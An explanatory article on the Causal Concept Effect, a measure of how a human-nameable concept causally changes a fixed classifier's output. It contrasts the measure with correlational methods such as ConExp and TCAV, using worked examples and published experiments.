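# The Causal Concept Effect: Measuring How a Human-Interpretable Concept Changes a Neural Network's Output

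## Concepts, classifiers and causal questions

The Causal Concept Effect (CaCE) measures how much a trained neural network's output depends on a property that people can name, such as "car" or "blonde hair". It is the average change in the output when someone makes the property present in the input rather than absent. The measure belongs to interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain why trained networks produce their outputs. Goyal, Shalit and Kim (2019) proposed it in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* because many existing explanation methods pick up correlations in the data that may not affect the network's decisions.

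*The Causal Concept Effect* opens with the example of a network that labels photographs. In the training photographs, cars and bicycles tend to occur together, with a correlation of 0.8. The photographs are varied enough, and the network powerful enough, that it recognises bicycles without relying on cars, so editing the cars out of the bicycle photographs hardly changes the "bicycle" score. Many explanation methods would still name "car" as a reason for the classification. "Car" does explain the classification in the sense that photographs with cars tend to get high "bicycle" scores, but not in the sense that the presence of a car changes the score, which can be tested by editing the photographs. Someone deciding whether to use a network usually needs to know what changes the score. A hospital, for example, would want to know if a diagnosis depended on the lighting in the X-ray room.

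The car and bicycle case is hypothetical, but Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, had already made edits of this kind to real photographs. They removed one object at a time from images in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 labelled kinds of object, and used a second network to fill the hole with plausible background. In one photograph, the score for "keyboard" was 4.67 with only the keyboard removed and 1.99 with only the monitors removed. Averaged over all classes, in about 34% of cases the image without an object scored higher for that object than at least one image that still contained it but lacked some neighbouring object. For "mouse" the figure was above 90%, even though the network's average precision on that class was high (0.88).

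A second experiment, on networks that label every region of a street scene, also involved cars. Removing a car markedly changed the labelling of the road in 21% of cases and of the sidewalk in 22%. The networks may have been responding to flaws in the filled-in patch. Shetty and colleagues reply that the disturbances clustered in a few pairs of objects, whereas flaws in the filling would have disturbed everything. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since some objects leave holes that are harder to fill.

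Keyboards and monitors appear together in photographs much as cars and bicycles do in the hypothetical case, but only the "keyboard" score depends on the neighbouring object. Counting how often two things appear together in the training images therefore cannot show what a network depends on.

### Classifiers, concepts and explanations

Here, a classifier is a trained network f that maps an input to a score for each of a set of classes. The network is fixed, meaning that it is not trained any further. The scores may be probabilities between 0 and 1, or raw numbers that a final function turns into probabilities. The keyboard scores above are raw. That network used the sigmoid function, which would turn 4.67 into about 0.99 and 1.99 into about 0.88, so the network would probably label both images as containing a keyboard. A change to the input can therefore move the score a good deal without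 changing the label.

An image classifier receives an array of pixel values, but people do not think about photographs in pixels. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe this as a mismatch between the space of pixel values and internal activations and the space of ideas such as "striped" or "curly". A common tool, the saliency map, marks each pixel by how strongly a small change in it would alter the classifier's score. It may show that a region matters without showing which nameable property of the region matters. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), people instead want to know whether the concept "human" mattered, whether "glass" or "paper" did, and which mattered more.

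A concept is a property a person can name, treated as a variable with two or more values. In the simplest case it is 1 when the property is present and 0 when it is absent. Objects are concepts, but Goyal and colleagues also include "night time" and "brightness above some threshold". A class the network predicts, such as "bicycle", can also be a concept. A single pixel is trivial to change, but an image may have millions of pixels, each with hundreds of possible values. There are far fewer concepts worth asking about, but they are harder to change. Adding a car to a photograph, for example, requires a process that can produce the new image.

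Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers a single prediction, such as why the network called one photograph a bicycle, while a global explanation covers a whole class, such as what leads the network to call photographs bicycles. Combining local explanations does not automatically give a global one. Kim and colleagues give the example of saliency maps for two pictures of cats, with the ears brighter in one map than in the other. A reader cannot tell from these maps how much ears matter to "cat" in general, and would have to go through the pictures one by one to form a view.

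CaCE is mainly a global measure, and Goyal and colleagues argue that misleading correlations are most harmful in global explanations. Within a single image, the pixels completely determine the output, so no probability is involved and correlations have nothing to distort. Goyal and colleagues make an exception for local methods that alter pixels using a model learned from data. A summary over thousands of images, by contrast, reflects whatever tends to occur together in them.

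### Causes, confounders and interventions

Statisticians and computer scientists have a standard vocabulary for distinguishing correlation from causation. They developed it for questions about medicine and society, long before anyone applied it to classifiers.

A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. For example, an arrow runs from the height of a flagpole to the length of its shadow, because a taller pole casts a longer shadow, while a shadow that lengthens towards evening does not change the pole's height. A correlation between height and shadow length would not show which one affects the other.

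A structural causal model also supplies an equation for each variable, giving its value as a function of its causes and of independent noise, meaning circumstances that the model leaves unexplained. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, use the example of two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a dry forest. They consider one version in which either match is enough to burn the forest down and another in which it takes both. Both versions have the same causal graph, with an arrow from each match to the fire, but the equation for the fire differs. To work out what would have happened if the first arsonist had kept his match, one replaces the equation for that match with "not dropped" and solves the model with the other equations unchanged. The second match still burns the forest down in the first version but not in the second.

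Confounding is an association between two things that arises because something else varies along with both. The usual example is a barometer, whose reading falls before a storm only because low air pressure both moves the needle and brings the bad weather. A low reading is therefore a good reason to expect a storm, unless someone has turned the needle down by hand.

The do-operator represents an intervention, such as turning a barometer's needle by hand. The expression do(reading = low) means that something from outside sets the reading to low, whatever the air pressure is. On the graph, this deletes the arrow from air pressure to the reading and leaves every other arrow in place. The probability of a storm is higher than usual given a low reading, but stays at its usual level under do(reading = low).

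The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out the philosopher James Woodward's conditions for a change to count as an intervention in this sense. First, the intervention alone must fix the value of the variable. Second, it must not affect the outcome by another route, as when patients recover because of the act of taking a pill and not because of the drug in it. Third, it must not depend on anything that separately affects the outcome, as when an experimenter checks the air pressure before deciding where to put a barometer's needle. Fourth, it must leave the other causes of the outcome as they were. Flawed patches in edited photographs can violate the second condition. If removing a car leaves a smear and the network responds to the smear, the change in the score is not an effect of the car.

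The average treatment effect is the average difference between the outcome each case would have with some treatment and the outcome the same case would have without it. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, illustrate it with an online forum where each post carries a male or a female icon, and ask how the icon affects the number of "likes". Suppose that male is the default, that only experienced users ever change it, and that experienced users write more popular posts. In an invented example, posts by experienced users get 20 likes and posts by newcomers get 10, whatever the icon. Every post with a female icon then comes from an experienced user and gets 20 likes. If half the posts with a male icon come from newcomers, those with a male icon average 15 likes. The gap between the two icons is 5 likes, even though the average treatment effect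 is zero. If the forum assigned icons at random and stopped users from changing them, the gap would disappear, apart from chance differences.

### From concept to image to output

The same thing happens when the cases are photographs and the treatment is a car. Suppose an analyst selects all the photographs that contain cars and averages their "bicycle" scores. Cars and bicycles tend to appear together, so these photographs contain more bicycles than the rest of the collection, and probably more streets and daylight too. The average is high even if the cars themselves have no effect on the network's output. If the analyst instead takes a set of photographs and adds a car to each, the number of bicycles stays the same, and any change in the scores must come from the car (or from faults in how it was added). In general, adding a property to inputs changes only that property and whatever it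 causes, while selecting inputs that already have it also brings in everything that usually accompanies it.

The following graph, adapted from Goyal and colleagues, shows how the pieces fit together.

```
other circumstances ────┐
                        │
bicycle ────────────────┼───>  image  ═══>  output of f
   ┆                    │
car ────────────────────┘
```

The objects in the scene, the background, the light, the camera angle and the camera's processing together produce the pixels. The dotted line shows that bicycles and cars tend to occur together for reasons the graph leaves out. No arrow runs directly from a concept to the output because a fixed classifier's only input is the image.

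In the causal graph, the concept is a cause of the image, even though the classifier works in the other direction, from image to label. *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models* (2011) illustrates this with handwriting. A person intends to write a 7, the intention moves the hand, and the movement produces an image of a 7. A program that reads the digit infers a cause from its effect. The same graph applies to text. Feder and colleagues describe a classifier that predicts a diagnosis from a doctor's written notes. The patient's condition and the hospital's house style both shape the notes, and the notes determine the prediction. One can then ask whether the prediction would change if another hospital had written up the same patient with the same condition.

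The step in the graph from image to output can be computed by running the classifier on any image. The step from concepts to image is usually unknown, because nobody can write down the equations that determine the pixels in a picture of, say, a street with a car in it. This hardly matters for a few concepts. To find the effect of overall brightness, for example, one can brighten every image and run the classifier again. Finding the effect of cars, eyeglasses or hair colour requires a way to produce a believable image with the concept changed.

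In medicine, no one can observe the same patient both with and without a drug, so half of the comparison is always missing. With a classifier, anyone who can obtain the same image with the concept changed can get the missing score by running the network again, so the difficulty is in producing that image.

### Where the idea came from

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces causal models of this kind to the American biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. A related philosophical view holds that changing a cause in the right way changes its effect. Early versions tied this to free human action, which made it hard to talk about the causes of earthquakes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and Woodward replaced human action with the intervention, which is defined by its causal features, regardless of who or what carries it out. Critics object that this defines causation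 in causal terms. The objection matters to anyone hoping to reduce causation to something else, but finding out whether cars change a classifier's score doesn't require such a reduction.

Halpern and Pearl built an account of explanation on this basis. They define an explanation as a fact that the person asking does not yet know for certain and that would, if true, be a cause of what needs explaining. The same fact can therefore explain an illness to one person but not to another who already knew it. Goyal and colleagues use a much narrower notion, in which the explanation is the causal effect of a concept on the output, whatever the person asking knows.

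CaCE takes its use of concepts from earlier interpretability research. Been Kim, a co-author of the CaCE paper, had already worked with colleagues on TCAV, a method that lets users define a concept by supplying example images. TCAV scores the concept's importance for a whole class by measuring how sensitive the output is to a learned direction inside the network. CaCE keeps the nameable concepts and the global scope, but intervenes on the concept instead of measuring sensitivity.

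## The definition of the Causal Concept Effect

The 2019 paper described how concepts lead to images in words and with a causal graph. Goyal and colleagues revised it in 2020, with Amir Feder as an additional author, and the revised version begins with two equations for how an image comes about. With slightly adapted notation, they are:

```
(C0, C1, ..., Ck) = h(ε)
I = g(C0, C1, ..., Ck, ε′)
```

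C0 is the concept under study, such as "car", and C1 to Ck are the other concepts, such as "bicycle" and "night time". ε and ε′ are noise. The function h turns noise into a value for every concept, for example a car, a bicycle and no night. It chooses these values jointly, so concepts can be correlated, as when cars and bicycles usually appear together. The generative process g takes the concept values and further noise, which determines details such as the car's colour and the camera angle, and produces the image I.

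Nobody has to know h or g for the definition to make sense, just as nobody has to know the equations of the human body to define the effect of a drug. They matter because they show exactly what an intervention changes:

```
(C0, C1, ..., Ck) = h(ε)        draw all the concepts as before
C0 = 1                          overwrite the concept under study
I = g(1, C1, ..., Ck, ε′)       produce the image
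```

A scene to which h assigned no car now gets one, and a scene that already had a car keeps it. The bicycles, the street and the daylight stay as h set them. Because h assigns all the concepts at once, no concept in this model causes another, so changing C0 cannot change C1. For example, if "driver" is another concept, adding a car does not add a driver.

### Definition 1

CaCE compares the average output under two interventions:

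```
CaCE(C0, f) = E_g[f(I) | do(C0 = 1)] − E_g[f(I) | do(C0 = 0)]
```

f is the fixed classifier, and f(I) is its output for the image I. E_g is the average over all the scenes that the equations can produce, with images made by g. The first term is the average output when every scene has a car, and the second is the average when no scene has one. Their difference is the average treatment effect, with the concept as the treatment and the classifier's output as the outcome.

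If the output is a probability, CaCE lies between −1 and 1. It is positive if the concept raises the probability on average and negative if the concept lowers it. CaCE is 1 only if the probability is 0 for every image without the concept and 1 for every image with it. Recoding the concept as "no car" changes only the sign of CaCE.

Raw scores, unlike probabilities, have no upper or lower limit. A CaCE measured in probabilities also depends on how confident the classifier already was. For example, if a car added exactly 2 to the raw score of every image, the CaCE in raw scores would be 2 for any collection of images. But when the sigmoid function converts those scores to probabilities, an image that goes from 3 to 5 gains about 0.04 in probability, while an image that goes from −1 to 1 gains about 0.46.

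With several classes, f(I) is a list of numbers, or vector, and so is CaCE. Its "bicycle" entry, for example, is the effect of cars on the "bicycle" score. If the scores are probabilities that add up to 1, the entries of CaCE add up to 0, because any probability that one class gains must come from the others. With two classes, the entries are then equal and opposite, and Goyal and colleagues report only one. The entries need not add up to 0 in networks that score each kind of object separately, as in the experiments with keyboards and monitors. In such a network, adding a car could raise both the "car" and "bicycle" scores.

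Ranking concepts by importance is awkward when each effect is a vector. In an experiment with ten classes, the 2020 version reports a mean absolute difference. In *LIBERTy*, a set of test data for explanation methods, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) add up the absolute values of the vector's entries. Neither summary shows which classes' outputs increased and which decreased.

### A worked example

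Suppose a classifier's "bicycle" score depends only on whether the image contains a bicycle and whether it contains a car. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | No car | Car | Change from adding a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bicycle | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Bicycle | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

A car raises the classifier's predicted probability of a bicycle only when there is no bicycle. If there is one, the classifier detects it with or without the car.

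If half the images contain bicycles, putting a car in every image gives an average score of 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.625. Removing every car gives 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.475. The CaCE of "car" is the difference, 0.15. If 90% of the images contain bicycles, the two averages are 0.845 and 0.815, and the CaCE is 0.03. In general, the CaCE is 0.30 times the share of images without bicycles.

The CaCE does not depend on how often cars and bicycles occur together. The intervention overwrites whatever value h gave to "car", so only the overall share of bicycles matters. If half the images have bicycles, the CaCE is 0.15 whether the two objects always appear together or never do. Their co-occurrence would affect what Goyal and colleagues call ConExp, the difference between the average scores of images that already have cars and images that do not.

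The CaCE of "bicycle" depends in the same way on how common cars are. It falls from 0.70 when half the images contain cars to 0.58 when 90% do, because the classifier already gives a fairly high score to images with a car and no bicycle.

### Classifier, process and population

In the example, the CaCE of "car" falls from 0.15 to 0.03 because the population, the mix of scenes that h produces, changes. The classifier f and the generative process g stay the same. The subscript in E_g refers only to the generative process, but the average is also taken over scenes. The CaCE therefore depends on the classifier, the generative process and the population, so "the effect of cars on this network" is incomplete unless the generative process and the population are also specified.

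In the 2019 version, Goyal and colleagues let the analyst choose which distribution of images to average over. It can differ from the training data, and the choice should depend on where the analyst wants to explain the classifier's output. They give the example of averaging only over images that the classifier gets wrong. This freedom is useful because a network may behave differently on the images it will be used on. It also means that, with the invented scores above, an analyst could report any CaCE from 0 to 0.30 by choosing the share of images that contain bicycles.

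Averaging over the misclassified images also requires comparing each one with a changed copy of itself, which the 2020 equations do not directly provide. Those equations use newly drawn scenes, but an analyst can identify the misclassified images only after running the classifier on them.

The generative process matters because there are many ways to add a car to an image. The car can be large or small, in the foreground or half hidden behind a tree. Goyal and colleagues built a test set by pasting a single object into photographs of rooms, always at the same size and in the same position, to keep out unrelated variation. The CaCE they measured is the effect of that object in that position, and another object of the same kind could have a different effect.

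*RATE* (2024) describes a method for measuring how a concept in a text, such as sentiment, affects the score a reward model gives to a language model's response. A second language model follows an instruction to rewrite each response so that the concept changes. A different instruction generally produces different rewrites and so changes a different concept. For example, "make this more positive" and "make this more enthusiastic" could lead to two different effects, even though both might seem to change sentiment.

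Toker and colleagues build the process themselves. They write equations for the concepts and then have the language model GPT-4o turn each set of values into a text, such as a job applicant's personal statement, so GPT-4o is part of g. They can calculate effects from this known process, but the results apply to statements written by GPT-4o, and a classifier might respond differently to statements by real applicants.

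### Concepts with many values

Definition 1 covers concepts that are either present or absent. Many concepts have more values. A restaurant review, for example, may be positive or negative about the food, or may not mention it. The definition extends to such concepts by comparing two values at a time:

```
CaCE(c → c′) = E_g[f(I) | do(C0 = c′)] − E_g[f(I) | do(C0 = c)]
```

This is the effect of changing the concept from c to c′. The reverse change has the same effect with the opposite sign, so a concept with N values has N(N − 1)/2 distinct comparisons, or 45 for ten values. The comparisons are not independent. For example, the effect of changing "negative" to "positive" equals the effect of changing "negative" to "not mentioned" plus the effect of changing "not mentioned" to "positive", because the average for "not mentioned" cancels out.

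The effects of successive changes add up to the effect of the direct change only if every comparison uses the same population. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to edit real restaurant reviews so that only the opinion on the food, service, ambiance or noise changed. Other workers then rated the edited and unedited reviews from one to five stars. Going from negative service to no mention of service raised the rating by 0.91 stars on average, and going from no mention to positive service raised it by another 0.53, for a total of 1.44. The direct comparison of negative with positive service gave only 0.98. The averages come from different sets of 857, 938 and 851 pairs, because most reviews lacked an edited version for every value. These are effects on human ratings, but averages of a classifier's outputs over different sets of reviews can fail to add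 up in the same way.

The 2020 version of the CaCE paper also proposes a single number for the effect of moving from one value c to the others. In the notation used here, the printed formula is:

```
(1/N) Σ E_g[f(I) | do(C0 = c′)] − E_g[f(I) | do(C0 = c)]
```

The sum runs over the N − 1 values c′ other than c, but the formula divides by N, so it can give a nonzero effect when there is none. For example, a classifier that outputs 1 for every image ignores all concepts, so every effect should be 0. But if the sum covers only the first term, the formula gives (N − 1)/N − 1 = −1/N, which is about −0.33 for a concept with three values.

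The printed formula has no brackets, so the sum could also cover both terms. The constant classifier then correctly gets 0, but all other results are too small by a factor of (N − 1)/N. For a concept with two values, this halves the effect given by Definition 1. Dividing by the number of terms and adding brackets solves both problems:

```
1/(N − 1) Σ ( E_g[f(I) | do(C0 = c′)] − E_g[f(I) | do(C0 = c)] )
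```

In an invented example, a classifier's average score is 0.2 when an intervention sets the weather to sunny, 0.5 for cloudy and 0.8 for rainy. The average effect of moving away from sunny weather is (0.3 + 0.6)/2 = 0.45. The printed formula gives 0.23 if the sum covers only the first term and 0.30 if it covers both.

The corrected average can still be 0 when the concept affects the score. Moving from cloudy to sunny weather lowers the score by 0.3 and moving from cloudy to rainy weather raises it by 0.3, so the average effect of moving away from cloudy weather is 0. To avoid this, Abraham and colleagues define an "absolute causal concept effect", which averages the absolute values of the pairwise effects. For the weather, this gives (0.3 + 0.6 + 0.3)/3 = 0.4. The result measures the overall size of the concept's effect but doesn't show which value raises the score.

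*Walk the Talk* (2025) uses a related measure for language models that answer questions. It compares the probabilities of the model's answers before and after a change to the question, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and averages over all the alternative values of the concept. The divergence is never negative, so effects in opposite directions cannot cancel, but again the measure does not show their direction. It also applies to one question at a time, not a population.

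### Effects on the classifier and effects in the world

CaCE is an effect on the classifier's output. The same intervention may have a different effect, or none, on the true label.

Goyal and colleagues show the difference with drawings of a single bar. The label is the bar's orientation, horizontal or vertical, and the concept is its colour, red or green. Changing a bar's colour does not change its true label. When 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical bars in the data were red, the trained network ignored colour, and the CaCE of colour was 0. When nearly all the horizontal bars and almost none of the vertical ones were red, the network learned to use colour, and the CaCE of colour was 0.585.

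In the restaurant reviews, the concepts do affect the true label, since better food leads to a better rating. Abraham and colleagues trained BERT, a widely used language model, to predict the number of stars, and measured each concept's effect on its predictions. The table gives the average change in predicted stars when the opinion of a concept goes from negative to positive.

| Concept | Effect on human ratings | Effect on the classifier |
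|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues regard the two sets of effects as well aligned, and the concepts come in the same order in both. But the effect of service is about 45% larger on the classifier than on people, and the effect of ambiance is about 37% larger. Some of this difference may come from the reviews used, since the human figures cover the whole dataset, including the training set. For someone who wants to know what the classifier does, the relevant figure for service is 1.42, its effect on the classifier.

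A difference between the two effects is not always a fault in the classifier. In one of the datasets built by Toker and colleagues, a classifier predicts a patient's disease from their description of their symptoms. The disease causes the symptoms, so giving someone a headache does not change which disease they have, and the effect on the true label is zero by construction. All five models they tested changed their predictions when the description gained or lost a headache. The absolute changes in the class probabilities added up to between 0.36 and 0.53 on average, out of a possible 2. Because a headache is evidence about the disease, a classifier that ignored headaches would diagnose poorly.

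Colour also has no effect on the true label in the drawings of bars, but relying on it is a mistake there because nothing about horizontal bars makes them red. If the proportions change, the network will start to make errors. Both classifiers have a nonzero CaCE for a concept that does not affect the label, and the definition does not distinguish between them. Deciding whether a classifier should respond to a concept requires knowing how the concept and the label are related.

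### When the effect is zero

A CaCE of zero means that the average output is the same under both interventions. It does not prove that the classifier never uses the concept. In the invented bicycle example, the classifier adds 0.30 to the "bicycle" score when a car appears without a bicycle. If every image in the population contains a bicycle, this never happens, and the CaCE of "car" is exactly zero. The CaCE can also be zero when a concept raises the score for some images and lowers it equally for others.

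Statisticians have long distinguished between an average effect of zero and an effect of zero for every individual. Ding (2014), in *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference*, contrasts the two as null hypotheses, the first named after Jerzy Neyman and the second after Ronald Fisher. Fisher's hypothesis implies Neyman's, but not the other way round. A CaCE of zero corresponds to Neyman's hypothesis, and the claim that the concept never changes the output corresponds to Fisher's.

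In a medical trial, researchers see each patient's outcome either with the treatment or without it, so they have to test indirectly whether the average effect is zero and whether the effect is zero for every patient. Ding found that the usual tests can reject the first hypothesis without rejecting the second, which is contradictory because the average can only differ from zero if at least one patient's effect does.

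A single pair of images that differ only in the car disproves Fisher's hypothesis if the classifier gives them different scores. Proving the hypothesis is much harder because it would require checking every scene and every way of adding a car, and a test set contains only some of these.

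## Why association gives a different answer

An analyst who cannot add cars to photographs can still compare photographs that have cars with photographs that do not. Goyal and colleagues call this comparison ConExp, short for conditional expectation:

```
ConExp(C0, f) = E[f(I) | C0 = 1] − E[f(I) | C0 = 0]
```

The formula for ConExp is the definition of CaCE without the do-operators. ConExp is easy to calculate because it needs only images, a concept label for each one, and the classifier's scores.

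The invented score table for the "bicycle" classifier shows how far the two measures can differ. Suppose that half the images contain bicycles, and that cars appear in 90% of the images with a bicycle and 10% of the images without one. Out of every 100 images, the numbers and scores are then:

| | No car | Car |
|---|---|---|
| No bicycle | 45 images, score 0.05 | 5 images, score 0.35 |
| Bicycle | 5 images, score 0.90 | 45 images, score 0.90 |

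The 50 images with cars have an average score of 0.845, and the 50 without cars average 0.135. ConExp is the difference, 0.71, while the CaCE of "car" in this population is 0.15.

Cars account for only 0.03 of the 0.71 difference in average score. Removing the cars from the 50 images that have them would lower the average score of those images from 0.845 to 0.815. The remaining 0.68 exists because 45 of those 50 images contain a bicycle, compared with 5 of the 50 without cars.

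### Adjusting for the other concept

Analyzing images with and without a bicycle separately removes the distortion. Among images with a bicycle, the average score is 0.90 with or without a car, so the gap is 0. Among images without a bicycle, the gap is 0.30. Each group makes up half the population, so the average gap is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15, which is the CaCE.

This is backdoor adjustment. The "backdoor" is the path in the causal graph that leads from "car" back to whatever makes cars and bicycles occur together, and from there through "bicycle" to the score. Holding "bicycle" fixed blocks the path. With B for "bicycle", the adjusted and unadjusted averages are:

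```
E[f(I) | do(C0 = c)] = Σ_b E[f(I) | C0 = c, B = b] P(B = b)
E[f(I) | C0 = c]     = Σ_b E[f(I) | C0 = c, B = b] P(B = b | C0 = c)
```

The adjusted and unadjusted averages differ only in their weights. The adjusted average uses the share of images with a bicycle in the whole population, while the unadjusted average uses that share among only the images with a car, or only those without one.

Bicycles are the only confounder in the example. In real photographs, cars also tend to appear with streets, daylight and many other things, and the adjustment is correct only if it covers everything that varies with the concept and also affects the score. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this, but believe that in most cases adjusting for some confounders is better than adjusting for none. It can be worse. If one confounder raises ConExp by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.2,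 the two cancel out and ConExp is correct, so adjusting for only one of them introduces an error of 0.2.

Adjustment also requires images of every combination. If no photograph showed a bicycle without a car, the analyst would have nothing to put in that cell of the table and would have to edit images or generate new ones to find the CaCE.

ConExp equals CaCE when the concept is independent of everything else that affects the score. In the equations for how images are generated, this means C0 is independent of the other concepts and of the noise ε′. For example, if half of the images with bicycles and half of those without had cars, both measures would be 0.15. The two also agree if the concept varies only with things the classifier ignores, or if distortions happen to cancel.

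### When association hides an effect

Confounding can also hide a real effect. Suppose a classifier gives a "street" score of 0.2 + 0.4B + 0.3C, where B is 1 if the image contains a bicycle and C is 1 if it contains a car. Adding a car always raises the score by 0.3, so the CaCE of "car" is 0.3. But if the bicycles in this collection are mostly on paths where cars cannot go, bicycles might appear in only 10% of the images with cars, compared with 85% of the images without cars. The average score would then be 0.54 for both groups, so comparing them would show no effect.

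```
With cars:     0.2 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.3 = 0.54
Without cars:  0.2 + 0.4 × 0.85       = 0.54
```

ConExp is 0 because the images without cars lose 0.3 for lacking a car but gain 0.3 from their extra bicycles. If none of the images with cars contained a bicycle, ConExp would be −0.04, and cars would appear to lower the score even though they always raise it. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. A ConExp near zero is therefore no evidence that a classifier ignores a concept, unless the analyst has reason to think that nothing else varies with that concept.

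### How TCAV scores a concept

ConExp uses only the classifier's output. TCAV, an earlier method by Kim and colleagues, also uses the activations, which are the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. The analyst picks a layer and treats the network as two functions. The function a(x) turns an image x into that layer's activations, and h turns those activations into a raw score for one class.

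Suppose an analyst wants to know how much stripes matter to the class "zebra". The analyst runs pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures through the first part of the network and records the activations. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to that boundary and points towards the striped examples. The separation is rarely perfect. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, put the usual accuracy at 80% to 95%.

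Next, the analyst takes each photograph of a zebra and calculates how fast the "zebra" score changes as its activations move along v. This rate is the directional derivative S(x):

```
S(x) = lim (δ → 0) [h(a(x) + δv) − h(a(x))] / δ = ∇h(a(x)) · v

TCAV = (number of class images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class images)
```

A TCAV score of 0.8 means that a tiny step in the "striped" direction raises the "zebra" score for 80% of the zebra photographs. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes 0.5, the neutral value, as the score to expect from a random direction. Any two sets of pictures will produce some vector, even if the pictures have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the vector many times, typically 500, with different random pictures, and accept a concept only if a statistical test shows that its scores differ from 0.5. In one layer of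 a widely used network, this test rejected "dotted", which had scored high for zebras.

### Where confounding enters

The derivative comes from the network itself and does not depend on which concepts occur together, but the vector comes from example pictures, so anything that distinguishes the concept examples from the random ones can influence its direction. In a harmless example, Kim and colleagues trained a vector on pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were pinstripes, presumably because CEOs wear suits.

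A simpler kind of vector makes the link with ConExp exact. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, replace the linear separator with the average activation of images that have the concept minus the average activation of images that lack it. If the second part of the network is linear, so that h(a) = w · a + b, the sensitivity along this vector is:

```
∇h · v = w · (E[a | C = 1] − E[a | C = 0])
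       = E[h | C = 1] − E[h | C = 0]
```

The last line is the ConExp of the raw score, calculated on the example pictures. If pictures with cars contain more bicycles than pictures without cars, the "car" vector points partly towards bicycles, and the sensitivity is wrong by the same amount as ConExp. For real networks the equality is only a guide, because the computation after most layers is not linear and a trained separator weights the activations differently.

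Pahde and colleagues prefer the difference of averages because a separator also uses signals unrelated to the concept that help it tell the two sets apart. They added artificial concepts, such as a timestamp on skin photographs, and compared each altered image with the original to find the concept's true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction, although the separator told the sets apart better. But averaging removes only signals that vary independently of the concept. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that if other concepts vary with the label, the vector points along a mixture of concepts, and recommends taking all the examples from one class. This follows the reasoning of backdoor adjustment because it compares images that are alike in the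 confounding concept.

Even carefully chosen examples may not separate two concepts if the network represents them along overlapping directions. Nicolson and colleagues call such concepts entangled and note that a TCAV score for one then includes the effect of the other. In a skin cancer task, entanglement made the scores impossible to interpret, and the choice of negative examples substantially changed what a concept vector meant. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) is one of several later attempts to separate correlated vectors after training.

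Because TCAV counts only the signs of sensitivities, even a slight mixture of concepts in a vector can have a large effect. In an invented example, a layer has one activation for bicycles and another for cars, and the "bicycle" score depends only on the first. The "car" vector has a component of nearly 1 towards cars and 0.02 towards bicycles. The sensitivity S(x) is then 0.02 for every image, so TCAV is 1.0. If the bicycle component were −0.02, TCAV would be 0. TCAV goes to an extreme because cars have no effect of their own on the "bicycle" score that could outweigh the error. *α-TCAV* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no count with smooth scores, since the sign is unstable when the sensitivity is close to zero.

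### The coloured bars

Goyal and colleagues compared CaCE, ConExp and TCAV on drawings of red and green bars. They trained a small network with three fully connected layers to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and retrained it for each mix of colours. They could calculate the true CaCE of colour exactly by redrawing every test bar in the other colour and averaging the change in the output. The effects below are on the "horizontal" score, with red as the concept.

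| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True CaCE | ConExp | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.000 | 0.213 | 0.766 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.395 | 0.699 | 0.968 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.476 | 0.987 | 0.967 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.585 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

When each class had equal numbers of red and green bars, the CaCE was zero and TCAV also indicated that colour did not matter. When 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars were red, the network still learned to ignore colour given enough training data, so the CaCE was again zero, but the TCAV score was 1.0.

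The ConExp of 0.213 in the top row comes almost entirely from the mix of bars. A network that recognises orientation perfectly outputs about 1 for a horizontal bar and about 0 for a vertical one, so its average output for red bars is about the share of red bars that are horizontal. With equally many bars of each orientation, that share is 60/(60 + 40) = 0.6, and the share of green bars that are horizontal is 0.4. ConExp should therefore be about 0.2 for any accurate classifier, including one that receives the drawings in black and white.

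When colour and orientation are strongly correlated, ConExp barely distinguishes a network that uses colour from one that ignores it. If 99% of the bars in one orientation and 1% in the other were red, the same calculation would give a ConExp of 0.98 for a network that used only orientation and 1 for a network that used only colour, although their CaCEs would be 0 and 1. A few unusual bars in a test set could change ConExp by more than this difference of 0.02.

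ConExp ranks the four networks in the table correctly, and TCAV nearly does. TCAV does much worse in the 90/10 case, where a network that ignored colour got a higher score than the network with a CaCE of 0.476. TCAV also failed to distinguish between networks in the experiment where Goyal and colleagues pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers. In the four settings with the strongest bias, the true CaCE ranged from 0.226 to 0.611, while TCAV was 1.000 in all four.

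### Does TCAV rely only on correlation?

Goyal and colleagues say that many existing methods rely "solely on correlations", and that in the 90/10 case the correlation between colour and label caused TCAV to give misleading results. The results support their claim about the 90/10 case, but their general claim about many existing methods is too strong.

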